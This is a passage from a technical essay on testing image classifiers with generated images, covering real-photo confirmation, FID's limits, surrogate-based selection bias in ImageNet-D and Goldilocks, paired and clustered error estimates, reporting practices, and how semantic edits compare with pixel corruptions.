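The most convincing evidence that the generator didn't cause a failure is seeing the same failure on real photographs. A few photographs are enough to confirm a large effect. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of full plates. If it did equally well on empty ones, it would fail on all five photographs of five different empty plates only about once in 100,000 tries. Five failures would therefore be strong evidence that it does worse on empty plates, although they couldn't show whether its true accuracy on them was 6 per cent or 20.

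Smaller effects need many more photographs. To detect the grass's effect, a fall from 90 to 75 per cent, a tester would need about 100 independent photographs in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level. A handful of real plates can therefore confirm the effect of emptiness but not the size of the effect of grass. The photographs should also be of different plates, because ten pictures of the same plate are not ten independent tests.

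Existing collections of photographs cost less, but results on them are harder to interpret. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by nuisance attribute. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs scored around 95 per cent on generated snow, rain and fog up to a slider value of 1.5, and declined after that. It still did better on the generated weather than on the real photographs. They attributed this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, size and noise. But real bad weather may also be harder than generated weather, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations because the real photographs have no matching versions in good weather.

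They also tested whether training on generated changes helps with real pictures. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of their images and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 37.6 per cent on ImageNet-R, a collection of real paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.2 to 78.1 per cent. The gain suggests that the generated styles share useful features with real ones. Fine-tuning a second network on unchanged generated images would have separated the effect of the styles from that of the additional training.

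### FID and realistic appearance as evidence

Papers often support their test images with a low FID. It summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of features from a neural network, then measures

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Li and colleagues report an FID of 15.57 for ImageNet-E's random backgrounds and 34.99 for ImageNet-9. The lower score supports their claim that repeated blending looks more like ImageNet than cutting and pasting does, but it doesn't show that the backgrounds cause the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-E's images.

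FID measures artifacts and the intended change together. Snow moves an image's features away from those of ordinary photographs even in a real photograph, so FID can be high for a perfect edit and low for one that changes nothing. FID also describes a whole set of images. If the food is missing from the images of one class in a thousand, the averages hardly change, but the test result for that class is useless. Accuracy can also differ greatly between sets with similar FIDs, such as the random-word images and LANCE's edits. ResNet-50 lost over five times as much accuracy on LANCE's edits.

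FID values from different papers are rarely comparable because they depend on the reference photographs, the resolution and the number of images. The covariance of the usual 2,048 features is hard to estimate from several hundred images, and small sets tend to have higher FID values. FID is most useful within one test, for comparing two generators on the same unchanged scenes or checking that a sham edit is about as far from the source as the real edit.

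Li and colleagues also used Energy and GradNorm, two methods that use a trained network to estimate how closely an image resembles its training data. The scores for ImageNet-E largely overlapped with those for ImageNet, which makes a gross mismatch between the two datasets less likely. But these methods can only detect differences that affect the network's outputs or gradients, and similar score distributions don't show that each edit left the rest of the photograph unchanged.

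Human judgements of realism have a similar weakness. The raters who gave LANCE's images 4.2 out of 5 were judging how easy it was to tell that AI had made them. People notice a sixth finger or a missing shadow, but they may overlook a faint texture that a network responds to. A classifier may also easily recognise a picture that looks obviously artificial to a person. The empty plates would pass this inspection because an empty plate on a lawn looks realistic. The problem was visible only in comparison with ImageNet's own plates, so raters should see the generated images of each class next to the dataset's photographs and list the differences.

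## Selecting test images and computing the result

After checking the labels and controlling for artifacts, a tester still has to decide which images to keep. This choice alone can change the accuracy drop by more than ten points, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found with ordinary photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new pictures for ImageNet's classes from Flickr and showed each one to at least ten crowd workers to measure its selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed its class. From one pool of candidates, they built three test sets, each with ten pictures per class, and removed mislabelled pictures by hand.

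| Rule for choosing the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of ImageNet's own photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten pictures with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The results varied by 14 points depending on the rule, about as much as accuracy varied across all the tested convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

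Even the first rule, which looks neutral, made the test harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noise in the ratings. Flickr has many unclear pictures, and some of them happened to get generous workers. Those pictures then counted as matches for ImageNet photographs that really were clear. In a simplified model with $n$ ratings per picture, a share

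$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

of the selected set follows the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. If both are 2, ten ratings leave 29 per cent of the set effectively unfiltered, and forty ratings leave 9 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 workers per picture and corrected for the noise. Of the original 11.7-point drop, only about 3.6 points remained unexplained.

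The same bias can arise when a tester keeps generated images because people rated them as recognisable as real photographs. The tester can correct this by having new people rate the chosen images and discarding the ratings used to choose them.

### ImageNet-D: keeping what four models miss

*ImageNet-D* deliberately keeps the most difficult images. It pairs each of 113 object categories found in both ImageNet and ObjectNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for a total of 61,811 combinations. Stable Diffusion generated the images from plain prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field".

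Most of these images were easy. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, recognised 95.8 per cent of the objects with changed backgrounds, 94.0 per cent of those with changed textures and 93.8 per cent of those with changed materials. It scored 74.64 per cent on ImageNet's photographs. As in Bansal and Grover's test, CLIP's similarity to the generator probably helped.

To make the test harder, the researchers kept only images that four *surrogate models* all misclassified. Three were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. Graduate students then removed invalid images, and crowd workers checked the labels. Each batch of up to 20 images included one obvious match, one obvious mismatch and two repeated images, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. Agreement on the sampled images was 91.09 per cent. The final test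 has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 have changed backgrounds, 498 changed textures and 573 changed materials.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-D (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 12.0 | 60.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 | 55.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 46.1 |
| LLaVa | 79.3 | 49.7 | 29.7 |
| LLaVa-1.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 | 17.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 16.8 |

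The vision-language models LLaVa, LLaVa-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 took an easier test. Each had to choose between the correct category and one wrong category, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and LLaVa's 49.7 per cent is no better than that. The wrong category was the one that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked as most likely, so a model that makes the same mistakes as CLIP is at a particular disadvantage.

### Why the result is not a failure rate

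A failure rate is the probability that a model $f$ errs on an image drawn from some defined set, such as all generated pictures of these objects. ImageNet-D estimates a conditional probability instead:

$$P(f \text{ is wrong} \mid \text{all four surrogates are wrong})$$

How far the two differ depends on the share $q$ of the pool that the selection keeps. Accuracy on the pool is a weighted average of accuracy on the kept images and on the rest:

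$$A_{\text{pool}} = q\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{rest}}$$

*ImageNet-D* doesn't give the size of the pool, but its supplement describes a training experiment with 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. The 4,835 test images are therefore at most about 4 per cent of the pool. If $q$ is 4 per cent and ViT-B/16 gets 90 per cent of the remaining images right, its accuracy on the whole pool would be 87 per cent, which is 15 points higher than on ImageNet. On the selected test images alone, its accuracy is 60 points lower than on ImageNet.

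The surrogates score zero on the selected images by construction. The paper's ResNet-50 baseline scores 10.2 per cent, so it presumably has different weights from the ResNet-50 surrogate. If so, retraining the same architecture was enough to correct about a tenth of the errors.

The researchers also applied their selection rule to ImageNet's real photographs, which contain no requested change. They wanted to find out whether generated images reveal shared failures as well as real ones do, but the result also serves as a control for selection.

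| Model | All ImageNet photographs (%) | Photographs that all surrogates missed (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVa | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

Selection alone lowered CLIP's accuracy on real photographs by 57 points, more than the 46-point drop on ImageNet-D. Some of the selected photographs probably have wrong labels or show several objects, which would lower accuracy further. Even so, the size of the ImageNet-D drop is weak evidence of how much harder the new backgrounds, textures and materials make the task.

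The low scores are good evidence that models share failures. If errors were independent, a new model would do as well on the selected images as on the rest of the pool. Accuracy on the selected images kept falling as the researchers added surrogates, up to eight, though more slowly after the fourth. The selected images also help explain what goes wrong. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks".

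Comparisons between models are less reliable, because models related to the surrogate tend to share its errors. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with text in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models to remove the easy questions from four datasets, then tested all the models on the remaining questions. On one dataset, most models scored 80 to 90 per cent before filtering, but none scored above 45 per cent after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Models did especially badly when they came from the same pretrained network as the filtering model. Filtering also left a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

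Since three of ImageNet-D's four surrogates are versions of CLIP, the test probably disadvantages other CLIP models. CLIP ViT-B/16 still beat ViT-B/16 by 10 points, so its true lead may be larger. A fairer test would use surrogates from several model families and exclude models closely related to them from the comparison.

### Goldilocks: searching for a difficult caption

ImageNet-D tries every combination and keeps the failures. A newer method searches for a difficult scene step by step. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, aim for changes that are larger than pixel corruptions but smaller than a move to sketches or cartoons. For a photograph labelled "dragonfly", the procedure is as follows:

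1. Start from the caption "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Ask a language model, GPT-6 Luna, for ten variants. Each adds another object, changes the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting.
3. Discard captions with a perplexity of 80 or more.
4. Generate one image from each remaining caption with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion.
5. Discard images in which an object detector, OWL-ViT, finds no dragonfly.
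6. Run a surrogate classifier, ResNet-50, and choose the image with the highest loss, meaning the one for which it gives the correct label the lowest probability.
7. Keep that image's caption and return to step 2 for another addition, up to a depth of three.

At depth three, the dragonfly is in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets and perched on a porcelain teacup.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a caption of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

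$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big).$$

A value of 80 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely tokens. The limit removes garbled captions, but a fluent caption that describes an impossible scene can pass, as the one about orbiting planets did.

For classification, this procedure uses only the label of the original photograph. The generated dragonfly isn't the photographed one, so the two pictures are not a matched pair. For visual question answering, the search starts from a human-written caption of the photograph and preserves more of the scene.

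Sivakumar and colleagues report that accuracy falls by about 45 per cent on image classification and 23 per cent on visual question answering, where drops reach up to 41 per cent. The classification tests cover ImageNet and four datasets of food, cars, scenes and textures. The question-answering tests use Gemma-4 12B as the surrogate and include only questions whose answer is a physical object, because the detector must confirm that the answer is still in the picture. Questions about colour, number or position need other tests.

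The method is also much faster than LANCE. It takes 1.68 minutes of computing per image for three rounds of edits, while LANCE takes 19.35 minutes for one round.

Accuracy falls steeply with depth and also depends on the generator. The table gives the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50, the surrogate in the main experiments.

| Generator | Depth 1 (%) | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 3 (%) |
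|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0 | 49.5 | 24.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3 | 40.5 | 21.3 |

At depth 1, changing the generator shifts accuracy by 16 points. By depth 3 the three generators are within 3 points, partly because accuracy has less room to fall. A companion table comparing perplexity models reports 31.6 per cent at depth 3, rather than 24.0, for what appears to be the same standard setting. The two tables may use different source images, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

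**The no-edit control.** Sivakumar and colleagues also generated unedited images from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Accuracy on these fell by at most 1 per cent compared with real photographs, and for some models it rose. SDXL's ordinary artifacts therefore don't explain the drop on edited images. But the researchers didn't select the control images for difficulty, so the control can't separate the effect of an edit from the effect of choosing the hardest image.

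That second effect can be large. ImageNet has roughly six accepted images per source photograph at each depth. If a surrogate gets 90 per cent of unedited images right and its errors are independent, always keeping the hardest of six would reduce its accuracy to $0.9^6$, or 53 per cent, without any semantic change. Other models would lose less accuracy because they don't share all its errors. For a matched control, a tester would generate several unedited images per class, pass them through the same detector and keep the one with the highest surrogate loss.

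Choosing the images that surrogates find hardest also appears to lower other models' scores, by an amount that varies with the object in the image. For edits that six different surrogates often chose as the hardest, Sivakumar and colleagues compared the chosen images with other edits of the same source at the same depth. Three models that had played no part in the selection lost 11.9 points on images with a hot-air balloon and 9.4 on those with a telephone booth, but only 2 to 3 points on those with a chandelier, a ceiling or a room. The balloon result has another possible explanation. ImageNet has a balloon class, so a model that answers "balloon" may have correctly named the other object in the picture.

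To audit the labels, seven people looked at 699 images that the detector had not filtered and reported whether they saw the labelled object, the model's answer, both or neither. The detector's decisions matched theirs on 521 images. It rejected 99 images that did show the object and accepted 79 that didn't. The main text reports 84 per cent as the detector's recall, but a caption in the supplement reports it as precision. The counts fit precision, because a recall of 84 per cent would mean that 99 of the detector's 100 rejections were mistakes.

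With a precision of 84 per cent, about one in six accepted images doesn't show the labelled object. Selection by surrogate loss can make this worse, since a classifier usually gives the label a low probability when the object is missing. If each of six accepted images had an independent 16 per cent chance of being invalid, 65 per cent of the groups would contain at least one invalid image, and the surrogate would often select it. The actual share of such groups is probably lower, because invalid images tend to occur in the same difficult classes and some participants may not have known what a Leonberger looks like. The audit doesn't measure how many of the selected images are invalid, which is needed to correct the drop for wrong labels. ImageNet-D avoids this problem by having people check the images after selection.

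Goldilocks and ImageNet-D are useful for finding possible weaknesses, which a tester can then measure on new images. If benches in swimming pools look difficult, the tester can generate 100 more with new random seeds, remove only the invalid ones and report accuracy on the rest. If accuracy is still low, the scene itself is difficult for the model, but if it rises, the original failures depended on details of the selected pictures.

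### Analysing an unselected sample

Suppose a tester has edited a random sample of photographs and kept every image that passed the label checks. For each pair, let $d$ be 1 if the model is right on the comparison image and wrong on the changed one, −1 if the reverse happens, and 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong. With $b$ pairs of the first kind and $c$ of the second among $n$ pairs, the accuracy drop and its standard error are

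$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

In the earlier example of a 4-point drop on 1,000 pairs, $b$ was 60 and $c$ was 20, which gave a standard error of 0.9 points. If another model had $b = 240$ and $c = 200$, the drop would still be 4 points, but the standard error would be 2.1 points and a true drop of zero would be plausible. That model would also change its answer far more often, which matters to anyone who relies on individual answers.

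McNemar's test checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance. If the change had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test is too conservative for small counts. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail. With 9 flips one way and 2 the other, the exact *p*-value is 0.065 and the mid-*p* value is 0.039.

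To compare two models, the tester should subtract one model's $d$ from the other's for each pair and calculate the standard error of those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for language models because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. A single error bar per model can't replace it because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, the uncertainty of a difference depends on which two models are being compared.

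### Several edits of one photograph

These formulas assume independent pairs, but a tester often makes several edits of each photograph. If the dog in the original is small and half hidden, the model may fail on the snow, dusk and beach versions for the same reason. The edits also share one original, so if there are five, a single mistake on the original affects all five values of $d$.

Medical surveys that sample several patients from each practice have the same problem. They measure the loss of information by the design effect, for which *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula

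$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same group. For an image test, $m$ is the number of edits per photograph and $\rho$ is the correlation between their values of $d$.

Suppose a test set has 400 source photographs with 5 edits each, and the results for edits of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.4. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.4 = 2.6$, so the 2,000 edited images provide as much information as $2{,}000/2.6$, or about 770, independent ones. Suppose also that the model is right on 340 of the 400 sources, and that across the 2,000 pairs of source and edit, 260 answers change from right to wrong and 100 change from wrong to right.

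| | Treating all pairs as independent | Allowing for 5 edits per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sources and edits (%) | 85 and 77 | 85 and 77 |
| Accuracy drop (points) | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 95 per cent interval (points) | 6.2 to 9.8 | 5.1 to 10.9 |

Making more edits of the same photographs adds little. With 10 edits of each of the 400 photographs, the 4,000 images would be equivalent to about 870 independent ones, and further edits could never raise that figure above 1,000. Using 800 photographs with 5 edits each would also give 4,000 images, but they would be equivalent to about 1,540 independent ones.

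A tester doesn't need to know $\rho$ to calculate the interval. When every photograph has the same number of edits, it is enough to average $d$ over the edits of each photograph $k$ and treat the $K$ averages $\bar d_k$ as the data:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar d_k - \bar d)^2}$$

$\bar d$ is the overall drop. If filters have removed some edits and the groups differ in size, Miller's clustered formula does the same job by adding up the products of deviations within each group:

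$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(d_{ik} - \bar d)(d_{jk} - \bar d)}$$

The correction can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

McNemar's test needs the same adjustment. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers with those of their relatives, used a version by Durkalski and colleagues. In the notation above, its test statistic is

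$$\frac{\big(\sum_k \bar d_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \bar d_k^{\,2}}.$$

In the example, the ordinary statistic is 71 and the adjusted one is about 26. Both are far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, but the adjustment could easily make a smaller drop non-significant.

A mixed-effects model can jointly analyse the results of many vision models on the same test. It gives each vision model its own average and each photograph a random shift shared by all the vision models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this assumes a single variance for all groups. The approximation is poor if, for example, the edits of some photographs look alike while those of others vary widely. Comparing the result with that from Miller's formula is a practical check.

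Images of the same class can also depend on one another. If a generator leaves all the plates empty, every plate image is affected, however many photographs or seeds there are. ImageNet-D has 4,835 images in 113 categories, or about 43 per category. Even a correlation of 0.1 within categories would give a design effect of about 5, making those images equivalent to about 930 independent ones. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about classes outside the test should group images by class rather than by photograph.

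NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed items of a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so its accuracy on 2,000 particular images is known exactly and needs no interval. The intervals above estimate accuracy on the wider population and assume that the photographs are a random sample of it. They don't account for a biased filter or for selection by a surrogate.

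### What a report should disclose

An assessor needs to know how the testers made and chose the images, as well as how the models scored. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to state whether the evaluation used the full test set and, if not, how the testers chose the subset. For generated images, selection includes every step from the first prompt to the last filter.

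| Item | What to report | What an assessor can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Name, exact version, resolution, number of steps and guidance scale, with dates of use for a hosted editor | Whether someone else can make comparable images |
| Prompts | Every prompt, including instructions to any language model that wrote captions | Whether the prompts asked for ordinary scenes or deliberately confusing ones |
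| Seeds | The random seed of each image, and whether anyone tried several and chose one | Whether picking favourable seeds affected the result |
| Yield | The number of images attempted and the number left after each step, for each change and class | Where the filters removed most |
| Filters | Models, thresholds, questions put to people, and error rates on a human-checked sample | How many invalid images remain and how many good ones are missing |
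| Controls | Accuracy on regenerated images and sham edits, with the same selection as the test images | How much of the drop comes from the generator or the selection |
| Selection rule | Any model whose answers influenced the choice, and accuracy before selection | Whether the result describes a population or only shared failures |
| Results | Flips in each direction, the number of photographs as well as images, and clustered intervals | Whether a difference could be due to chance |

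The instructions to a language model can matter as much as the prompts for the image generator. Sivakumar and colleagues include their instructions in the paper, and these describe GPT-6 Luna as an "expert adversarial stress-tester". At depth one, the researchers ask the model for edits that are unusual but physically plausible. From depth two, they ask for a highly distinct element that will "further distract the scene" and no longer mention plausibility, which helps explain the orbiting planets.

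Dünkel and colleagues do well on the first three items. Their datasheet for CNS-Bench lists the class, shift, scale and generation parameters of every image, and includes a warning that some labels may be wrong. Two general forms for documenting evaluations, *Eval Factsheets* (2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), can hold this information alongside the usual details of a test. The worked examples in *Eval Factsheets* include ImageNet.

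Testers should also publish each model's answer to each image and identify the image's source photograph. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this in AI evaluation generally, because average scores hide faulty items. It assembles more than 10.7 million such responses to show that this is feasible. With a table containing one row per edited image, an assessor can remove the invalid images, group the rest by photograph or class, and recalculate the drop.

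## What semantic changes reveal that pixel corruptions miss

A short program can produce ImageNet-C's 75 altered versions of the validation set without a mask, a generator or a regeneration control. Semantic tests are worth the extra work only if they expose failures that a model's corruption score would not predict.

A corruption acts on the finished picture $x = g(y, a, u)$, so it degrades the animal and its surroundings together. An edit can replace the surroundings and keep the animal sharp. A network that recognises dogs partly by the lawns they stand on may answer correctly as long as noise leaves both dog and lawn visible, but fail when an edit removes the lawn. The two kinds of test may still agree, because a better network tends to do better on every kind of test.

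### Training against corruptions

Training that makes a network more robust to corruptions can make it less robust to some semantic changes. Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of robust training on ImageNet-E. One network was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Its mean corruption error, the summary score of ImageNet-C, was 69.32, compared with 76.7 for the standard network (lower is better). But when the animal covered only 5 per cent of the picture, it lost 24.23 points of accuracy, while the standard network lost 21.26.

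The table gives accuracy drops in points. The last column averages all ten edits, leaving out the control.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on source photographs (%) | Busier background | Random background | Animal at 5 per cent | Average of ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.69 | 13.35 | 13.34 | 21.26 | 15.72 |
| Stylised photographs | 91.57 | 12.19 | 13.58 | 24.23 | 16.98 |
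| Optimised noise (ANT) | 91.87 | 11.94 | 15.36 | 21.49 | 16.23 |
| Distortions from another network (DeepAugment) | 92.88 | 12.37 | 13.32 | 21.28 | 15.28 |
| Mixtures of altered copies (AugMix) | 93.50 | 8.38 | 12.94 | 21.42 | 14.70 |
| Adversarial examples | 81.96 | 13.62 | 15.25 | 25.51 | 18.99 |
| Balanced use of shape and texture (Debiased) | 93.34 | 11.45 | 12.12 | 19.27 | 14.22 |
| Many standard alterations | 94.55 | 7.38 | 10.42 | 17.46 | 11.82 |

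AugMix seems to contradict the stylised result. It was designed for robustness to corruptions, yet it cut the drop on busier backgrounds from 13.35 to 8.38 points. About 1 point of that improvement comes from better tolerance of regeneration. The rest is a real gain, but a narrow one, because AugMix lowered the drop on random backgrounds by only 0.4 points and did not reduce the drop for small animals.

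Like AugMix, the stylised, ANT and DeepAugment networks all lost less accuracy than the standard network on busier backgrounds, but none lost less on small animals. This is probably because busier backgrounds have a noise-like texture, which makes them the ImageNet-E edit closest to a pixel corruption. Training on altered surfaces teaches a network to tolerate such texture, but not to recognise an animal in an unfamiliar place or at an unfamiliar size. With 4,352 source photographs, differences of about a point could be due to chance, but AugMix's 5-point gain and the stylised network's 3-point loss are probably real.

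Li and colleagues suspect that the stylised network relies too much on shape. It classified a sea urchin as an acorn, which has a similar outline, even though the texture was clearly an urchin's. A heat map showed that the urchin influenced the answer more than the background did.

Adversarial training raised the average drop in accuracy from 15.72 to 18.99 points, and training with larger distortions raised it further. These figures understate the difference, because the adversarially trained network had fewer correct answers to begin with. It lost 23 per cent of them on average, compared with 17 per cent for the standard network. It lost less on plainer backgrounds, however, dropping 4.75 points against the standard network's 7.30.

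The last two rows show that some training methods reduce every drop in the table. Li and colleagues also tried the opposite experiment, training a ResNet-50 with backgrounds randomly swapped in the 8,781 training images that had masks. The corruption error fell from 68.6 to 65.8, so training on a semantic change also helped with corruptions. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on ImageNet-E but by 1.5 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the network may have become better overall without becoming less dependent on backgrounds.

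### What general accuracy explains

Networks with higher accuracy on the source photographs usually have smaller drops on ImageNet-E. Swin-S, a vision transformer, scores 96.21 per cent on the sources and loses 10.20 points on average, while ResNet-50 scores 92.69 and loses 15.72. Earlier studies found a similar relationship for corruptions. Both kinds of test therefore partly measure how good a network is in general.

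A semantic test adds information when equally accurate networks fail in different ways. EfficientNet-B0 matches ResNet-50 on the source photographs (92.85 per cent) and has almost the same average drop (16.12 points). But it loses fewer points than ResNet-50 when the animal is rotated (19.11 against 25.12) and more on random backgrounds (15.64 against 13.34). The average drop would not show that EfficientNet-B0 is the better choice for someone whose camera often tilts.

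Vendrow and colleagues measured how far general improvement carries over to each of their 23 changes. For every change, they plotted many models' accuracy on the changed images against their accuracy on the unchanged generated images, and fitted a line:

$$A_{\text{changed}} \approx k + m\,A_{\text{base}}$$

At a slope $m$ of 1, each point of accuracy gained on unchanged images comes with a one-point gain on changed images, and at 0.5 with a half-point gain. Slopes were steeper for background changes than for lighting changes, with colour changes in between. For example, "in the water" and "in studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but better models gained more on the water images. Developers who work only on accuracy on unchanged images should therefore expect faster progress on backgrounds than on lighting.

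The images could account for part of this. If a fifth of the images for some change no longer show the object, better models can't score higher on those images, and a true slope of 1 would look like 0.8. Pencil sketches and embroidery lay far from all the other changes in both slope and average drop, and filters had removed two thirds of the embroidery images.

### Finding out what a model relied on

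Testing a network on corrupted images shows how much accuracy it loses, but not which part of the scene it relied on. In LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers, presumably because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs. Adding noise could not have revealed this, because it degrades the dogs and the sled alike.

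To find such dependences without looking through every picture, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes by their CLIP features and ranked the groups by how much they changed the network's confidence in the correct label. Recognition of howler monkeys depended on background colour, and recognition of seat belts depended on the type of vehicle, even where the vehicle was barely visible. Recognition of sunglasses depended on the medium, such as photograph or painting.

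In LANCE, background edits changed confidence most, followed by changes of medium. This ranking has limits, because networks tend to recognise LANCE's classes by context, and its background edits were the least reliable. LANCE also didn't vary object size. On ImageNet-E, making the animal small enough did more damage than most background edits.

The choice of measure also affects which model looks least robust. Prabhu and colleagues averaged the absolute change in confidence, which counts rises as well as falls. By that measure ResNet-50 was the most sensitive of the four models, but CLIP lost the most accuracy. A rise in confidence isn't a failure, though it can be just as informative as a fall, since it may show that the new background helps for the wrong reason.

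### Synthetic corruptions and real bad weather

There is better evidence for relying on corruptions in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared many models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They tested the models on Cityscapes images altered by the 15 standard corruptions, at the middle of five strengths, and on ACDC, which contains real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored the models by mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two regions cover, then averages the results over classes.

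The table shows the correlation between models' scores on real and synthetic images. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in real-image scores that a linear fit on the synthetic-image scores would explain.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.759 | 58 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75 |
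| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7 |

Models' worst score on any single corruption predicted their scores on real photos slightly better than their average score across corruptions did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather to compare models. This is reasonable for choosing the better of two very different models, but it goes too far for fog and night. The poor result for night isn't surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

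These correlations also compare the models' scores rather than how much those scores drop. A good segmentation model does well on both clear and foggy streets, so general quality alone could produce a high correlation. That would help explain why synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

To find out whether a semantic test adds anything to a corruption test, a tester needs results from many models on both, and on real photographs. The partial correlation then measures how well the semantic score $s$ predicts the real score $r$ among models with the same corruption score $c$:

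$$\rho_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{sr} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{rc}^2)}}$$

Suppose corruption scores correlate at 0.76 with real scores and at 0.80 with semantic scores. If semantic scores correlate at 0.85 with real scores, the partial correlation between the two, controlling for corruption scores, is 0.62, and the semantic test adds a good deal. If they correlate at 0.65 instead, the partial correlation is only 0.11, and the tester could have skipped the edits. The same calculation can control for ordinary accuracy.

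### Generated weather and real weather

A ResNet-50 did better on CNS-Bench's generated weather than on OOD-CV's real photographs of bad weather, even though Dünkel and colleagues raised the sliders to 3.0, above the benchmark's usual maximum of 2.5.

They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as size and noise. If they are right, generated weather isolates the effect of snow better, but forecasts based on generated images would underestimate errors in the field.

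A tester could check this explanation by reversing the edit, removing the snow from the real photographs while leaving their noise and size unchanged. If accuracy stayed low, the snow would not be the main cause. The edited photographs would need a regeneration control, because an editor can remove noise along with the snow.

The comparison used a single network, so it can't show whether networks rank in the same order on generated weather as on real weather. The segmentation correlations do compare rankings well, but they don't predict how many errors a model will make.

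Results on synthetic and real images agree better for individual failures. Most of the errors on rendered objects in 3DB recurred when researchers photographed the same scenes in a studio, and the failure on empty plates recurred with real plates.

### Backgrounds in real photographs

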